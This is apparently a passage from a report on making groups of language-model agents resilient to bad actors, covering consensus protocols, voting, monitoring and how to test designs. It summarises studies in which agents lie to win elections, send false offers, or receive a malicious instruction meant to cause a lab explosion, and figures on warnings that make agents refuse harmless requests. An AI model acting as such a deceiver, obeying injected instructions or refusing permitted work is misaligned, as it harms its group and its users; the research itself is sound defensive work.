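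Computer scientists call a wrong or inconsistent decision a failure of safety, and the lack of any decision a failure of liveness. Which is worse depends on what happens while the group is undecided. A group can keep watching a member it can't agree on whether to expel, but without an agreed catch limit, its members may overfish. Keeping the last agreed limit in force until members agree on a new one makes stalling less harmful.

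### Byzantine agreement

These rules assume that all members see the same votes. If agents send their proposals privately, a bad actor can send different proposals to different members. Suppose four honest agents propose 8, 10, 12 and 14 tons, and a fifth tells some of them 0 and the others 90. The first group calculates a median of 10 and the second a median of 12, so the honest agents reach different decisions even though they all followed the rule.

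*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem using generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors. All the loyal generals must adopt the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's plan. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so tolerating b traitors requires at least 3b + 1 generals.

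Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why three generals can't reliably agree if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 must attack to obey the loyal commander. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 can retreat by the same reasoning, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

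With a fourth participant, the honest agents can agree even if one agent lies. Suppose one agent announces a catch limit to three others, who tell one another what they heard and take the median. If the announcer honestly says 10 tons and one listener lies, each honest listener has two reports of 10 and one false report, so the median is 10. If the announcer is the bad actor and tells the three listeners 10, 12 and 90 respectively, they all end up with the same three numbers and choose 12.

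Signatures that nobody can forge make agreement easier. A lieutenant can no longer misreport an order, and a commander who signs two conflicting orders leaves proof. Lamport and colleagues showed that the loyal generals can then agree however many traitors there are. A shared log that shows every member the same entries also stops agents from telling different members different things. But a majority of bad actors can still choose the median, so neither signatures nor a log ensures a good decision.

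### Whether language-model agents reach agreement

The theorems show that a suitable procedure exists, but they don't show that agents will find one by talking. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 LLM agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

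Without any bad actors, only 41.6 percent of runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4 percent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 percent for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it was lower for larger groups. Mentioning in the prompt that there might be bad actors reduced Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. Warnings helped stop cheating in Vaid's programming experiments, but here they made honest agents slower to agree.

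Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four bad actors to eight honest agents. Valid agreement became rarer. When groups failed, they usually ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong number. With four bad actors, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop the game, so one hesitant agent could keep it going.

Both models are small and well behind current ones, and the bad actors used only one strategy. With only 25 runs per setting, the result for a single setting could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The experiment is better evidence that stalling deserves attention than of how often today's agents would stall.

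A simple filtering program can help agents agree. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, had 15 honest agents play a similar game using Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Before an agent saw the latest proposals, the program removed the highest and lowest, dropping as many from each end as there were bad actors. In one set of ten runs with two bad actors, this raised the agreement rate from 10 to 100 percent. Without the filter, groups facing six bad actors never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

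A designer doesn't need to know the exact number of bad actors. When Anand and Pappas set the filter to remove six proposals from each end, groups agreed in every run with four, two or no bad actors. Without the filter, groups with no bad actors agreed only 60 percent of the time.

The bad actors in this experiment didn't know about the filter and always pushed towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer one could propose values within the range of the honest agents' proposals. The honest agents also had nothing to gain from any particular number. Agents that earn more from a higher catch limit may refuse to move towards the others, so agreement is probably harder in a social dilemma.

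### Choosing between written answers

Written answers have no order, so a group can't discard the highest and lowest as it could with numbers. An earlier protocol, CP-WBFT, favours answers from agents that report high confidence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested it on teams of seven that included two weak agents and a liar that always reported full confidence. When every agent could talk to every other, the average accuracy of all seven agents, including the liar, fell from 69 to 14 percent after discussion on 30 commonsense questions.

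Lee and colleagues propose a protocol that ignores what agents claim about their own confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and rates its own answer.
2. It reads the other agents' answers and rates those too.
3. It discards the worst of the answers that it rates below its own, up to a fixed number.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest, and the process repeats.

In the same setting, the seven agents' average accuracy was 69.5 percent both before and after discussion. The protocol protected the honest agents from the liar, though it didn't make them more accurate on average. It depends on agents being able to recognise a bad answer.

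*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a protocol in which all the workers answer at once and separate evaluators score every answer on five criteria. In many older protocols, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. Several bad leaders in a row can delay a decision, and voters may accept a mediocre answer because they see no alternative.

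The protocol combines these scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 15, 16 and 17 points and two colluders give it 0, the median is 15, whereas the mean would be 9.6. The method requires most evaluators to be honest, and it works best if they don't all make the same mistakes.

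Both protocols are for questions with right answers, so they could help a group estimate how many fish are in the lake, but not decide how to divide the catch.

### Who talks to whom

A bad actor's influence also depends on how messages travel between agents. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put one faulty agent into each of six existing team designs and tested the teams on programming, maths, translation and judging texts. The designs were linear, where each agent passes its work to the next; flat, where all agents talk to one another; or hierarchical, where an agent above the others compares or directs their work.

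*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different ranking, based on more than 29,000 runs. The agents worked properly, but some messages were lost, delayed or incomplete.

| Structure | Drop in performance with one faulty agent | Tasks completed despite communication faults |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Flat | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical | 5.5% | 3.2% |

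The faults differed, so different kinds of redundancy helped. A faulty agent sends wrong content, which other agents can catch if they have something to compare it with. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams, the agent at the top saw several versions of an answer. When a message goes missing, a second route for the same information helps.

Flat teams had such a route at the stage where it mattered most, when one agent passes its evidence to another that checks it or makes the decision. If that message never arrived, flat teams succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than linear ones. When faults occurred at earlier stages, the success rates of the two structures differed by less than one point. Switching to a flat structure turned between 19 and 27 percent of failed runs into successes, while switching to another model did so for at most 4.5 percent.

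A bad actor can lie or withhold information. To protect against both, a group should have at least two agents do important work independently and let each report directly to whoever makes the decision. Withholding part of a message may be especially hard to notice. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, 76 percent of the failures caused by incomplete messages gave no immediate sign of a problem.

*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more links and more agents generally help when failures are random. But a bad actor doesn't fail at random, and every extra link gives it another agent to persuade, so adding links is safest when agents check what they receive.

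Huang and colleagues tested two ways of checking the messages that agents send each other. One changed each agent's instructions so that it could challenge the messages it received, and the other added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. Using both recovered up to 96.4 percent of the performance lost to a faulty agent, in one linear and one flat design. However, the faulty agent never produced the final result. A hierarchical team may do much worse if the bad actor is at the top, and an inspector has similar power.

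The agents in each of these teams also shared a goal. An inspector that wants the program to work has no reason to let errors through, but an inspector in a mixed-motive group, such as a fishery, might gain by approving its own owner's false catch report or rejecting a rival's true one. The experiments are good evidence about how to get accurate information to the agents that need it, but not about whether those agents will use it for the group's benefit.

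### Agents that write their own laws

In some newer experiments, agents with conflicting interests make the rules themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extended GovSim's fishery so that five agents could propose laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each law, the agents voted, and the software carried out any law that won a majority. A law could cap catches, impose fines, move resources between agents or expel a member.

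When the lake could feed everyone, 75 percent of groups with laws survived 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5 percent of groups without laws. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. When the lake could feed only four of the five agents, almost no group survived without starvation, with or without laws.

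The agents often proposed expelling members so that the rest could survive, but they rarely approved it. Only 1.6 percent of the proposals that showed whom they would expel became law, compared with 35.4 percent of catch limits. Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone didn't reliably solve the problem. Under scarcity, 15 percent of the groups with such an agent survived without starvation, compared with 27.5 percent of groups that voted after reasoning at length. With only 40 runs of each type, that difference could be due to chance.

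Agents' votes on an expulsion depended heavily on how the ballot presented it. Rehm varied when one law would take effect. Agents approved the law 8 percent of the time when the ballot named a member whom the law would expel at once, and 55 percent of the time when the expulsion would come later and the ballot named nobody. Most agents understood what they were voting for, since two-thirds of their explanations for votes on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion.

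A bad actor could exploit this by proposing a law that seems general but only one cooperator is likely to break. Naming the member whom the delayed law would expel reduced approval to 33 percent, so a ballot should list the members a law is likely to affect later as well as those it affects now. A procedural rule may also help. When Rehm told agents that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, approval for expelling another member without these fell by 28 percentage points.

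Rehm didn't plant any bad actors, and these expulsions were meant to save food, not to punish misconduct. Agents may be more willing to expel a member that has clearly exploited them.

### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) let agents in a similar commons elect a leader every cycle. In groups of eight, four agents were candidates, with instructions that made them more or less selfish, and the other four voted. The winner's policy guided the group, but each agent still chose its own catch.

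Groups with elected leaders earned 55.4 percent more than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6 percent longer. Voters mostly chose candidates who cared about the group, and the most selfish candidates often got no votes. Elections helped mainly by keeping out bad leaders. In runs with GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, groups lasted an average of 1.1 of 6 cycles under a permanent leader of the most selfish type, 4.5 under elected leaders, and 5.8 under a permanent leader who cared about both itself and the group.

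Elections may explain only part of the improvement over having no leader. The groups with elections usually included several candidates instructed to care about others, while the groups without leaders had none. Electing leaders doesn't always help people either. Balmford and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which elected representatives did less to sustain cooperation.

Deception also weakened the elections. When three of the four candidates were self-interested, GPT-4o groups lasted an average of 3.9 cycles when told to be honest, but only 1.8 when allowed to lie. Leaders could deceive the group more easily because only they saw everyone's catches before reporting them. Publishing the catches would remove that advantage.

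The voting method can give a minority disproportionate power. Faulkner and colleagues used plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. If four cooperators split their votes equally between two good candidates while three colluders all vote for a third, the colluders' candidate wins with three votes to their two each. If voters could approve as many candidates as they liked, each good candidate could get four votes, and the colluders would lose.

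## Testing whether a design is resilient

Norms, monitoring, fines and voting may each work when tested separately but fail when combined. For example, a bad actor might use the vote to fine cooperators. Designers therefore have to test the whole combination, giving the agents the same powers they will have in actual use.

### The order of the tests

Once the designer has specified the bad actors and the level of cooperation to protect, the tests can run in this order:

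1. Run the group without bad actors. This rules out blaming a bad actor for failures that would have happened anyway.
2. Add bad actors one at a time. This rules out a hidden collapse just above the number tested, and gives the tolerance threshold.
3. Vary their type and timing. This rules out a defence that works only on agents that respond to fines, or only on those present from the start.
4. Let them adapt to the defence. This rules out success that depends on the attackers not knowing how the defence works.
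5. Remove them and keep measuring. This rules out lasting damage, such as cooperators who never start contributing again.
6. Repeat the tests without the defence. This rules out crediting the defence when the group would have coped without it.

Ng and Shen's market of trading agents illustrates the value of the first and last steps. Over 200 rounds, honest agents earned 347 points more with mediation than with talk alone. But the lead was already 41 points after the first 50 rounds, before any defectors arrived. At that rate, it would have reached 164 points by round 200, so nearly half of the final lead may have nothing to do with defectors.

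The number of defectors in that market also rose during a single run, from none to 4, 8 and then 16. By the time the honest agents faced 16, they had 150 rounds of experience, so the results don't show how they would have coped with 16 at the start. Separate runs for each number avoid this problem, and *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses them for every number of adversaries from zero to five.

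Ng and Shen report that earnings under mediation recovered within 10 to 20 rounds after each new group arrived. The defectors were still there, so this is evidence that honest agents learned to work around them, but not that the group would recover once they left. Ng and Shen also ran the strongest attacks only under mediation, so their results don't show how much worse the group would have done against those attacks without it.

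Switching off the defence in a system already in use may be too risky. Anagnou and Salge suggest using the system's logs to reconstruct its state at some moment, then replaying it from there without the rewards and punishments.

### Unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, places agents trained by reinforcement learning among unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) describes how each test combines a game world with a "background population" of agents trained in advance. The agents under test can practise in the world as much as they like, but they don't meet the background agents until the test. Their score is their own average reward, excluding the background agents' rewards.

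In resident mode, the agents under test are the majority, so the test can show whether their cooperation survives a few unfamiliar defectors. In visitor mode, they are the minority and must follow the others' conventions. A third mode fills the whole group with copies of one agent, which reveals agents that do well only by exploiting others.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped worse with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own, possibly because agents with a shared goal never meet anyone who exploits them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set from over 80 tests to over 250, including the apple-harvesting game in which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compared people with GPT-4 agents. The scores from 2021 and 2022 are out of date, but separating training partners from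 test partners is still useful. The method's main weakness is that the background agents don't look for flaws in the defence.

The 2024 Concordia contest, which drew entries from 25 teams, applied the same idea to language agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the entries differed only in the program each team built around it. The settings included workers deciding whether to strike and villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

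On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.426, and only five agents did clearly better than a simple baseline. The lowest-scoring agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These scores are weak evidence about current models. Most of the partners were also open to cooperation, so the contest tested cooperation with strangers more than resistance to bad actors. But several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the hidden ones, and a designer who keeps adjusting a defence against the same test attacks may run into the same problem.

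Other test beds cover different parts of the procedure. GovSim has a resource that can collapse, and *CoopEval* pairs different models with one another.

### Groups of hundreds

Most of these tests involve fewer than 20 agents, because asking a language model for every move is expensive. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut this expense by asking a model to describe a strategy in words and then turn the description into a short program that played the whole game. This made groups of up to 256 agents affordable, and it also lets people read a strategy before using it.

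Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies that put the group first ("Collective") and 512 that put the agent first ("Selfish"). The games were a public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a game in which everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed, and a game with a shared resource that regrew. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and players could see how many had cooperated but not who. Willis and colleagues tested every mix of Collective and Selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 random draws for each mix.

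In the public goods game, total earnings in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40 percent. Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish, because Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated more. In the resource game, Gemini groups of four did well with any mix of Selfish and Collective strategies, but groups of 64 achieved only half the possible welfare even when every strategy was Collective and there were no bad actors. A test with four agents would have missed this failure.

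Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 percent at the lowest possible total and 100 percent at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
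| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Contribution threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups probably did better because some of them consisted entirely of Collective agents by chance, and their high earnings encouraged others to copy them. If half of all users are Collective, this happens on average in one of every 16 groups of four, but almost never in groups of 64.

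The agents couldn't talk, punish, identify one another or change their programs during a game, so the experiment is best seen as a test of large groups without a defence. It also had no malicious agents. The main lesson is that a selfish minority may not stay a minority if users copy whatever earns most.

### Searching for a strong adversary

Most security evaluations use a fixed attack, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Defences typically do worse when attackers can first test their methods on the defended system and refine them.

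With LLM agents, the simplest way to search for a better attack is to keep rewriting the attacker's instructions. Ng and Shen's third version cut honest agents' earnings by 6.7 percent, but the fourth and fifth, meant as improvements, cut them by only 2.4 percent. The sixth, described earlier, was the strongest. Its agents made accusations and also sent 766 tempting trade offers that they didn't intend to honour. Later versions can be weaker, so a tester should keep every version and use the most damaging one. These were single runs, though, so the smaller differences could be chance.

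Reinforcement learning can automate the search, but a trained adversary isn't always stronger than a simple scripted one. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) trained agents in groups of six to share a resource fairly. At each step, an agent could claim a unit or leave it. If only one agent claimed the unit, it got all of it. If several did, part of the unit was wasted and they split the rest. Cooperators learned to contest a free rider's claims.

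When contested units lost 90 percent of their value, a defector trained against the group took about 20 percent of the resource delivered, close to its fair share of 17 percent. A script that claimed every unit took about 66 percent. The trained defector had learned that the group would contest its claims, so it mostly waited until the last quarter of the game. The script claimed regardless, and the cooperators gained almost nothing by contesting its claims. Savcı therefore reports whichever of the two adversaries did better. The trained defector represents a self-interested agent that the group can deter, while the script is closer to a malicious or faulty agent.

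A trained adversary can also be so destructive that it reveals nothing about the agent it attacks. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the following mixed-motive game. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the agent under test, and the second is its partner's.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
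|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Agent plays B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

If the partner's only aim is to minimise the agent's payoff, it always plays E. The agent then gets −1 whatever it does, so it can't learn to do better, and a good agent scores the same as a bad one. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the partner also ruins its own payoff.

The proposed remedy is to allow the adversary only strategies that would be the best reply to some possible partner. E is never a best reply, but C is the best reply to A, and D is the best reply to B. Against an agent that always plays A, the adversary now plays D, and the agent gets 0. This reveals a weakness that the agent can fix by playing A a quarter of the time and B the rest, which gets it 1.5 on average against either C or D.

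Rational policy gradient applies this rule to agents with neural networks. The adversary trains with a third agent, the manipulator, instead of against the agent under test, and learns to score as highly as it can. The manipulator calculates how its own behaviour will change what the adversary learns, and uses this to make the agent under test score badly when it later meets the adversary. The adversary therefore learns only behaviour that scores well with some partner. The researchers discard the manipulator after training. In practice, they also train the adversary a little with the agent under test, so that the adversary doesn't fail merely because that agent is unfamiliar.

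Lauffer and colleagues used the method to attack an agent in Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. The agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. It relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise, and the adversary moved anticlockwise. In a coin-collecting game, ordinary adversarial training reduced every agent's score to zero, so the scores couldn't be used to compare the agents. One version of the new method reduced the score of an agent trained only with copies of itself from 0.98 to 0.16. Agents that had trained against rational adversaries still scored 0.72 and 0.84.

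Another version of the method left the agent trained with copies at 0.96, so one failed attack is weak evidence of safety. Lauffer and colleagues also have not proved that the adversary always ends up rational, and most of their tests were two-player games in which both players wanted the same result. The method suits self-interested defectors and honest partners with different habits, but it deliberately excludes malicious agents that accept a loss to do harm. Testers should also run an unrestricted attacker and compare the damage it does with the minimum that even the best response would allow. In the matrix game, for example, −1 is the best score an agent can get against E.

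### The security tax

A defence can also stop agents from helping one another. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how defences affected both security and cooperation in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven LLM agents. They sent one agent a malicious instruction designed to make the group cause an explosion, and counted a run as secure if no explosion followed.

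They tested two kinds of defence. One added a warning to every agent's instructions, and the other, a "vaccine", gave every agent a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request. The passive versions of both encouraged agents to refuse malicious requests, while the active versions also encouraged them to alert others or stop the requests from spreading. In a separate test, they gave agents odd but harmless requests and recorded how often the agents complied. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models from 2024.

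| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive warning | 87% | 52% |
| Active warning | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

On average, the active warning and the active vaccine provided almost the same security, but the warning made agents refuse over a quarter of the harmless requests, while the vaccine caused no measurable increase in refusals. The results also varied widely between models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the active warning raised security from 81 to 100 percent but cut acceptance of harmless requests from 92 to 17 percent.

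Agreeing to odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and these agents shared a goal. In a mixed-motive group the tax could be higher, because a suspicious agent may also refuse trades or stop contributing. It could be lower if the agents already have good reasons to check requests. A test should report both how well the group resists bad actors and how well it works when there are none. The survey of threats to AI agents found that most evaluations leave out false alarms. It notes that a defence that stops 95 percent of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40 percent of legitimate behaviour.

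### How a test can mislead

Scripted defectors can make detection look too easy. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents play a stag hunt, in which hunting stag pays only if all four do it. The scripted bad actor always promises to hunt stag but hunts hare, which earns it 3 points and leaves the others with 0. By the second round, one honest agent had noticed the broken promise and concluded that hunting stag was too risky. A patient bad actor would be harder to detect because it would keep its promises for a while to win trust, which the scripted one never does.

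Testing a design with identical models can make cooperation look too easy, because the agents tend to interpret the situation in the same way. In Lauffer and colleagues' cooking game, agents trained with copies of themselves often scored close to zero when paired with agents trained by other methods. Testers should mix models from different developers, among both the honest agents and the bad actors.

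Models may also recognise a game from their training data, even under a different name. Anagnou and Salge discuss an experiment based on the El Farol Bar problem, a puzzle about when to visit a crowded bar. Agents behaved the same when the prompt just called it "Bar", but they may still have recognised the structure. A better check is to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong, and see whether the agents adjust.

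Prompts that mention possible attackers can change how honest agents behave, as happened when Berdoz and colleagues had agents try to agree on a number. A test's prompts should mention attackers only if the real system's prompts will.

Group size also affects detection. When contested units lost most of their value, Savcı's agents in teams of 48 barely reacted to a lone defector for about the first 30 of 100 steps, because one defector hardly changed the average behaviour they saw. When the share of defectors stayed at a sixth, the agents coped about as well in large teams as in small ones. A design that withstands one defector among six agents may therefore miss one among 48.

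Even a well-designed test proves little if it has few runs. Suppose a group gets through 25 runs without a failure. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval, puts the upper end of the 95 percent interval at

3.84 / (25 + 3.84) = 13.3 percent

where 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual value for 95 percent confidence. The true failure rate could thus be about 13 percent. A group that fails that often would still have about a 3 percent chance of getting through 25 runs without a failure. The table applies the same formula to other numbers of runs.

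| Runs, none of them a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 56% |
| 25 | 13% |
| 36 | 10% |
| 73 | 5% |
| 381 | 1% |

Peigné and colleagues report some results as "100% ± 0pp" after 36 runs, but the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 percent. The runs used only 12 different malicious prompts, three times each. If each prompt always gave the same result, the 36 runs would contain no more information than 12, and the failure rate could be as high as 24 percent. Similarly, ten agents playing for 20 rounds count as one run, not 200 independent observations, because each agent reacts to the others.

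Comparing two designs takes even more runs. A tester needs about 200 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 90 to 80 percent.

### A test plan for a shared budget

Suppose ten agents, each working for a different department, share a computing budget of 1,000 credits a month. If they overspend, the next month's budget shrinks by twice the excess. An agent that spends 10 credits too many gains 10 now and loses only 2 later, because all ten share the loss. If all ten do this, each gains 10 and loses 20.

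The norm is that each agent may spend a tenth of the current budget. The software caps each agent's spending at 300 credits. Everyone can see who spent what, and seven votes can suspend an agent for six months. The design must withstand any two bad actors. A run fails if the honest agents average fewer than 80 credits a month while the bad actors are present.

Arithmetic can rule out some designs. If two malicious agents spend 300 credits each and the other eight spend 100 each, the group overspends by 400. The next month's budget is then 200, or 20 credits each. If suspensions lasted one month, the attackers could repeat this every other month, and the honest agents would average 60 credits a month. With six-month suspensions, they would average about 89.

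The designer then tests the rest in simulations with models from several developers. The prompts describe an ordinary budget and leave out the name of the game, any mention of attackers, and the fact that the run will end after 24 months.

| Stage | Bad actors | Runs with the defence | Runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 100 | 100 |
| Screening | One, two or three; selfish, malicious or faulty; from month 1 or month 9 | 180 | 180 |
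| Adaptation | Two, which revise their plans after each practice run | As many as the budget allows | None |
| Final test | Two, using the most damaging attack found so far | 100 | 100 |

Screening runs each of the 18 combinations only ten times, so it can find likely weaknesses but not measure them. The faulty agents might misread the budget as ten times its actual size. During adaptation, the attackers know the rules and can read the logs of earlier runs. They might learn to overspend by amounts too small to provoke a vote, or to persuade others to suspend an honest agent. The candidates for the final test should also include a script that spends 300 whenever it can.

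The final test needs new runs, because the attack that looked worst in a few practice runs may have looked that way partly by luck. The bad actors leave after month 16, and the last eight months show how quickly the honest agents return to 95 credits each.

In every run, one honest agent also asks to spend 150 credits in a month when another agent needs only 50. The designer records how often the group allows this request and how often it suspends an honest agent. Comparing the baseline runs with and without the defence gives the security tax.

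The designer sets the pass mark before starting. If at most four of the 100 final runs with the defence fail, the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the failure rate is below 10 percent. With five failures, it is about 11 percent. The result is evidence that the defence works only if the group fails clearly more often without it.
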